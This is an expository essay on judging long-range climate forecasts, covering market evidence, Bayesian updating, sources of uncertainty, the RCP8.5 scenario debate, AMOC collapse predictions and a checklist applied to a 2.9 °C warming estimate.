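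Market prices are another check, because traders lose money when their probabilities are wrong. Wolfram Schlenker and Charles Taylor studied the prices of weather contracts for eight American cities from 2001 to 2020. Energy companies buy these contracts to insure themselves against a mild winter or a cool summer. Prices shifted over that period in line with the warming that climate models projected, and their pattern across cities and months matched the models better than it matched recent local weather. So traders took the models' trend seriously, and would have lost money if it had been badly wrong.

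But these contracts settle within months, and most public betting on climate concerns the current year or the next. Prices in a market for 2100 would be hard to read as probabilities because they would also depend on interest rates. If money safely earns 3% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in 2100 is worth only about 11 cents today. A price of 5 cents would then mean a probability of about 45%, and a small disagreement about interest rates would change that figure more than most new evidence about the climate. An exchange could fix this by paying interest on the stakes, but few traders will tie up money in a bet that settles after they die.

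The price would also depend on both future emissions and how strongly the climate responds to them. A trader who expected 2 °C of warming by 2100 might think that climate sensitivity is low or that cheap solar panels will cut emissions. Mark Roulston and Kim Kaivanto have proposed markets in which people bet on carbon dioxide and temperature together, so that the prices would show how much warming traders expect at each level of carbon dioxide.

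## Deciding how far to trust a forecast for 2050 or 2100

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so a reader has to judge it by the record of similar forecasts. That judgment depends heavily on which forecasts count as similar.

### Choosing a comparison class

Forecasts from different kinds of sources have such different records that a single failure rate would not describe any of them. Public figures who named a year for climate catastrophe have been wrong every time so far. Individual experts have a mixed record. Peter Wadhams was repeatedly wrong about Arctic ice, while James Annan won his bet on warming. Published models have mostly projected global temperature well, at least after a correction for forcing. The IPCC projected too much warming in 1990 and too little sea level rise in 2001.

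A new forecast should be judged by the record of earlier forecasts of the same quantity, made by the same method and over the same time horizon. Where someone read it matters much less. An IPCC projection accurately reported in a tabloid should be judged by the IPCC's record, while a date that an eminent modeller guesses in an interview should be judged by the record of experts' guesses.

A narrow class of past forecasts is more relevant but has fewer cases. The IPCC's 30-year projections of sea level would be ideal for judging a new one, but only a couple have reached their target dates. There have been hundreds of environmental warnings since 1960, but most have nothing to do with the sea. People can get the answer they prefer by widening or narrowing the class, so it's best to choose one before looking at its record and then try a second reasonable choice. If the two lead to very different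 answers, the track record can't settle how far to trust the new forecast.

### Updating on one more failure

Suppose a reader thinks the underlying science is equally likely to be good or poor, where "poor" means that climate models badly misjudge how much a given forcing warms the planet. Then a dramatic forecast in the press fails. Such forecasts fail often even when the science is good, because reporters favour worst cases and early dates. Say they fail 95% of the time if the science is poor and 80% of the time if it is good. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

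$$P(\text{poor} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

The failure has raised the reader's estimate from 50% to 54%. Ten independent failures would raise it to about 85%, but ten newspapers repeating one oceanographer's date count as one failure. Failures taken from a list that includes only failures shouldn't change the estimate at all.

The percentages are only illustrative, and a critic could dispute the 80%. If press warnings followed the science closely, they might fail only 40% of the time when the science was good, and one failure would then raise the probability of poor science to 70%. But many of the famous misses came from extending short trends or from misreading deadlines and worst cases, which suggests that the warnings follow the science only loosely.

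A failed model projection is much stronger evidence. Suppose that published temperature projections, after correction for forcing, miss half the time if the science is poor and 10% of the time if it is good. If a reader starts with a 50% chance that the science is poor, one miss raises that chance to 83%, while one hit lowers it to 36%. The 17 past temperature projections had 14 hits and three misses, which would leave only a 3% chance of poor science if the projections were independent. They weren't independent. If they amounted to only five independent tests with four hits, the chance of poor science would be 32%.

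Twenty years of rising forcing without warming would be even stronger evidence against the models. If the true trend is 0.2 °C per decade and neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5, a flat 20-year record is about three standard errors below that trend. Unless a huge volcanic eruption explained it, that result should convince almost anyone that the models were wrong.

### Uncertainty at different horizons

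The temperature models' record is more useful for judging a forecast for 2050 than one for 2100, because the main source of uncertainty changes with time. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, measured this with 15 climate models, each run under three emission scenarios. They divided the uncertainty in ten-year average temperatures into internal variability, differences between models given the same forcing, and differences between scenarios. If the three are independent, their variances add up, and the uncertainty as a fraction of the expected warming is

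$$F = \frac{1.65\,\sqrt{I^2 + M^2 + S^2}}{G}$$

Here $I$, $M$ and $S$ are the standard deviations from internal variability, models and scenarios, $G$ is the average projected warming, and the factor 1.65 gives a 90% range.

Internal variability stays about the same size while the warming grows. If chance shifts a ten-year average by 0.05 °C, that is nearly a fifth of the warming expected over one decade at the current rate of 0.27 °C per decade, but only 2 or 3% of the warming over 75 years. Model projections diverge as the planet warms, so their share of the uncertainty shrinks more slowly. Differences between emissions scenarios add very little uncertainty for about the first 30 years, because emissions take time to change the atmosphere and the ocean takes time to warm, but they add much more after that as their contribution grows quickly.

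Hawkins and Sutton found that the fractional uncertainty in global temperature was smallest about 40 years ahead. For the British Isles, where internal variability matters more, it was smallest at about 65 years. In most regions, internal variability accounted for 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in the first decade. Differences between models were the dominant source almost everywhere by the fourth decade, and differences between emissions scenarios were dominant over much of the globe by the ninth, though not near the poles.

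They acknowledged that 15 available models don't cover every possible response, and that they had left out carbon cycle feedbacks, such as warmer soils releasing more carbon dioxide. An earlier study with a simple model had put the contribution of internal variability 40 years ahead at about four times their estimate. They expected better methods to change the numbers but not the general pattern.

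The IPCC's 2021 report also shows emissions making more difference to warming later in the century. For 2041–2060, its central estimates are 2.0 °C of warming under a middle emissions scenario and 2.4 °C under a very high one. For 2081–2100, they are 2.7 °C and 4.4 °C. A forecast of global temperature for 2050 therefore depends mostly on the climate models, which have a fairly good record, while a forecast for 2100 depends just as much on emissions, which nobody has a good record of predicting 75 years ahead.

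### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The most heated argument about future emissions is over a scenario called RCP8.5. Researchers published it in 2011 as the highest of four standard pathways and named it after its forcing in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre, which is more than twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. It assumed a population of about 12 billion, slow technological progress, no climate policy and heavy coal use. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, reached the same forcing through rapid economic growth powered by fossil fuels.

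RCP8.5's designers took it from the high end of the scenarios without climate policy. But it was the only one of the four pathways with no climate policy, and many scientists, officials and journalists called it "business as usual", so readers could easily take a study of floods or harvests under RCP8.5 as a forecast of what would happen if governments did nothing new.

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that the coal assumptions were unrealistic. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that reaching 8.5 watts generally required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. They called the "business as usual" label misleading.

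Defenders of RCP8.5 reply that scenarios are "not predictions, but pathways to study possible climate futures", as Lewis writes in *RCP8.5’s end is progress but not evidence decarbonisation is fast enough*. An extreme scenario lets researchers look for tipping points and the limits of adaptation, and the effects of a strong forcing stand out clearly from the noise. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within about 1% of RCP8.5. That is weak support for the scenario's later decades, because the pathways had had little time to diverge. The other arguments justify using RCP8.5 in research, but not calling it business as usual.

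In April 2026, the group that designs scenarios for the world's climate models dropped SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions that high "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent emission trends. Skeptical Science reported that President Trump responded by posting that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" The group is not the IPCC, and RCP8.5 was an assumption about emissions, so dropping it does not change estimates of how much a given forcing warms the planet. But Trump's complaint is a fair criticism of people who presented RCP8.5 as the expected future.

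The new set has seven scenarios. In the highest, governments roll back climate policies and the spread of renewables slows sharply, leaving emissions in 2100 about a third above today's. Van Vuuren and colleagues say this is not business as usual. Pielke also notes that SSP5-8.5 served as a reference, whereas the new scenario is meant only for exploring high emissions. The medium scenario assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025. Across the set, warming by 2100 should range from around 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C. These are central estimates, and warming could still exceed 4 °C if the climate responds strongly, according to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. The range has also narrowed at the bottom, because even the lowest scenario now passes 1.5 °C for a time.

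Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They call each one plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they admit that this is a subjective judgement. Anyone who wants the chance of passing 3 °C therefore has to supply the missing numbers. Suppose a reader gives the high scenario a 10% chance, the medium one 50% and the lower ones 40% together, and thinks they would pass 3 °C with probabilities of 65%, 40% and 2%. The total is

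$$0.10 \times 0.65 + 0.50 \times 0.40 + 0.40 \times 0.02 \approx 0.27$$

Someone who trusts governments less might use 30%, 40% and 30%, and would get 36%. Both people could be using the same climate model.

Thousands of older studies report results for 2100 under RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5. These results remain useful if readers look them up by amount of warming instead of by year. For example, a crop loss calculated for 4.4 °C of warming is not a forecast for 2100, but the same simulation passes 3 °C several decades earlier, and its results for those years show what a 3 °C world might be like.

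### Beyond the tested range

Modellers can check their models only against the measured climate, which includes about 1.4 °C of warming. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* cites this as a reason for caution about predictions for a much warmer world, especially about tipping points, where a gradual push sets off an abrupt and often irreversible change. Carbon dioxide will keep trapping heat beyond 2 °C of warming, so models that have forecast global temperature well should still do so reasonably well at somewhat higher warming. Their record is a much weaker guide to events that haven't happened since measurements began.

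The best-known example is the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, loses heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. The flow partly sustains itself, because it carries the salt that helps the water sink. If warming or meltwater weakens the flow, less salt arrives, and the flow may weaken further. It is uncertain whether this feedback could shut the circulation down.

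Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, gave a date for the collapse. Direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in for its strength. They subtracted twice the change in the global average to remove the effect of global warming, then looked for signs that the circulation was losing stability.

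A marble in a bowl illustrates the idea. If the bowl becomes shallower, each nudge moves the marble further and it takes longer to roll back, so its movements grow before it finally escapes. Their equation for the circulation is

$$dX = -\left(A\,(X-m)^2 + \lambda\right)dt + \sigma\,dB$$

where $X$ is the temperature signal, $A$ and $m$ are constants, and the last term represents random nudges of size $\sigma$. The number $\lambda$ is negative while a stable state exists, and the state disappears when $\lambda$ reaches zero. Near the stable state, the variance of $X$ is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{|\lambda|}$, so growing fluctuations indicate how close $\lambda$ is to zero.

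They assumed that $\lambda$ was constant until 1924 and has since moved towards zero at a steady rate. In one version of the calculation, it reaches zero after 133 years, in 2057. By 1995, the midpoint of the last 50 years of data, 71 of those years would have passed. The formula implies that the variance would then be only about 1.5 times its original level, and the collapse date comes from extending that rise. Their preferred method gives 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109.

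Those figures reflect *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025), which reported a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years. The original range, 2025 to 2095, had already reached the public through summaries such as Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, which reported a possible shutdown "as early as 2025, and no later than 2095". A 95% range doesn't rule out later dates, and this one applied only if the method's assumptions were right.

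The choice of temperature signal affects the forecast far more than the coding error does. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global average once, as earlier researchers had done, instead of twice, the date moved to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288. They preferred subtracting it twice because the result agreed better with estimates of the flow for 1957–2004, but the range of 2037 to 2109 doesn't include the uncertainty in that choice.

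In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) made the more basic criticism that the Ditlevsens' method assumes a tipping point lies ahead, so it can't serve as evidence that one exists. They generated 10,000 artificial records from a system that cannot tip, adding a drifting average and noise that became more persistent over time, and the method gave a collapse date for every record. When they used a system that was approaching a tipping point at a steady pace, the method worked well with simple noise, but more persistent noise made its dates too early.

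Ben-Yami and colleagues also objected to the assumption that forcing would keep rising steadily. The Ditlevsens had noted that the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which determines the gas's forcing, has risen almost in a straight line. Ben-Yami and colleagues wrote that this would continue only under SSP5-8.5, a scenario that researchers have since retired. The Ditlevsens' date is therefore a projection that depends on very high emissions, and their method resembles the extrapolations that gave false dates for an ice-free Arctic.

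### Research on the Atlantic since 2025

Physical models produce conflicting results about the Atlantic overturning circulation. The Met Office's Jonathan Baker and his co-authors concluded that a collapse this century is unlikely. They defined a collapse as a flow below 6 million cubic metres per second, compared with about 17 million today. *Author Correction* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) later clarified that definition. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface, and the Atlantic supplies some of that water.

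Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026), in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes*, tested a common objection to such results, that climate models leave out meltwater from Greenland. They added a high but physically possible amount to a model and ran it to 2300 under SSP5-8.5. The Atlantic overturning flow fell to about 3.5 million cubic metres per second, compared with 7.5 million without the meltwater. This would count as a collapse by Baker's definition, but the decline was gradual, and in a separate run the flow recovered within about 50 years of carbon dioxide returning to its 2015 level.

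René van Westen and Henk Dijkstra of Utrecht University are more worried. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) inferred from the movement of fresh water in the South Atlantic that the circulation is heading for a tipping point. But they also found that results from the kind of statistics the Ditlevsens used depended on the years analysed.

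Two years later, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found that the speed of change may matter more than the amount of warming. In their model, the circulation survived 5.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but began to collapse at about 2 °C when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, which is close to the present rate.

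To get this result, they added a constant flow of fresh water that put the model close to its tipping point before any warming began. They consider this a correction, because they think climate models make the circulation too stable. Under a middle scenario, the circulation collapsed with this flow but recovered when they added less water. Whether the result applies to the real Atlantic therefore depends on how near the Atlantic is to a tipping point, which nobody knows.

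In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss the evidence. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, and that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose". They disagreed about whether the circulation has weakened since 1850 and whether realistic warming could push it past a tipping point. Less than three months later, BBC Science Focus published *A ‘monster web’ of ocean currents is set to collapse* (Kalvelage, 2026). Kalvelage had sailed with researchers off Greenland, but the title expresses far more confidence in a collapse than the specialists did, so the article belongs with the press warnings.

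Measurements will take a long time to settle the matter. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, report that the Gulf Stream has been shifting north near Cape Hatteras, which is indirect evidence of weakening. The review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations and their predictability* cites an estimate that detecting a decline directly takes 29 to 67 years of measurements. Counting from 2004, a decline would become detectable between 2033 and 2071.

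The year 2065 deserves very little weight. But the failure of other catastrophe forecasts is no reason to dismiss a collapse, because we can learn almost nothing about the Atlantic from those failures. Mehling and colleagues note that in 2021 the IPCC lowered from high to medium its confidence that no abrupt collapse will happen this century.

### Forecasts of harm to people

Even if the physical forecast is right, the harm depends on where people live, how rich they are and how well they prepare. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2007 Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 3,400 there, although the population had roughly doubled. By then the country had shelters and a warning system. Someone in 1970 who predicted the second storm perfectly but assumed that nobody would prepare for it could have overestimated the deaths by a factor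 of nearly 100.

Forecasts of harm also depend on a series of uncertain steps. If a region has an 80% chance of warming by a given amount, a 70% chance of severe drought if it does, and a 50% chance that farmers then fail to adapt, the chance that all three happen and crops fail is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. A journalist who calls each step likely can make the crop failure sound likely too.

Van Vuuren and colleagues deliberately left the effects of climate change on society out of all seven emission scenarios, partly so that researchers who later calculate the damage don't count it twice. In the high scenario, people therefore keep burning fossil fuels through more than 3 °C of warming as if it had done them no harm. A complete description of the future also requires separate studies of damage and adaptation.

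The high scenario assumes a world of nationalism and regional conflict, where countries would find it hard to adapt, but researchers can also combine the same warming with a richer and more cooperative world. A forecast of deaths or economic losses should therefore state its assumptions about society as clearly as its assumptions about temperature. Jehn (2026) found that scientists differ widely even on the physical effects of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, and asked whether it would bring "a frozen Europe or just somewhat cooler seasons".

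### A checklist for a new forecast

In September 2026, Dahlhausen (2026), in *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, summarised Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* for a discussion forum and gave "around 2.9°C of warming" for the scenario with current policies. Seven questions help to judge a statement like this:

| Question | Answer for the 2.9 °C forecast |
|---|---|
| What are the quantity, date and baseline? | Global average temperature in 2100, compared with 1850–1900 |
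| What does it assume? | Governments keep the policies of 2025 and add no new ones |
| Which method produced it, and what is that method's record? | Climate models have a fairly good record on global temperature; long-range emission forecasts have a poor one |
| What is the largest source of uncertainty? | The climate's response if policies stay frozen; otherwise, future emissions |
| Does it go beyond the tested range? | Yes, to about twice the warming so far |
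| Does it predict harm to people? | No |
| What could count against it early? | Warming that fails to slow down by the 2040s |

The sentence in the forum post leaves out the date and the baseline, which come from Van Vuuren and colleagues.

The forecast of 2.9 °C by 2100 can be tested before then. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, so the forecast implies about 1.5 °C more over 75 years, or 0.20 °C per decade. The current rate is 0.27 °C per decade. If policies stay the same and the rate is still that high in the 2040s, 2.9 °C will probably prove too low.

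The climate's response is uncertain too. The IPCC's very likely range for the TCR extends about a third either side of its central estimate of 1.8 °C. Applying the same proportions to the remaining 1.5 °C gives total warming of roughly 2.4 to 3.4 °C. This rough range leaves out unexpected changes in the carbon cycle, but the models' past accuracy is a good reason to take it seriously. The 2.9 °C figure is much less reliable as a prediction of actual warming in 2100, because it also depends on governments leaving their climate policies unchanged for 75 years.
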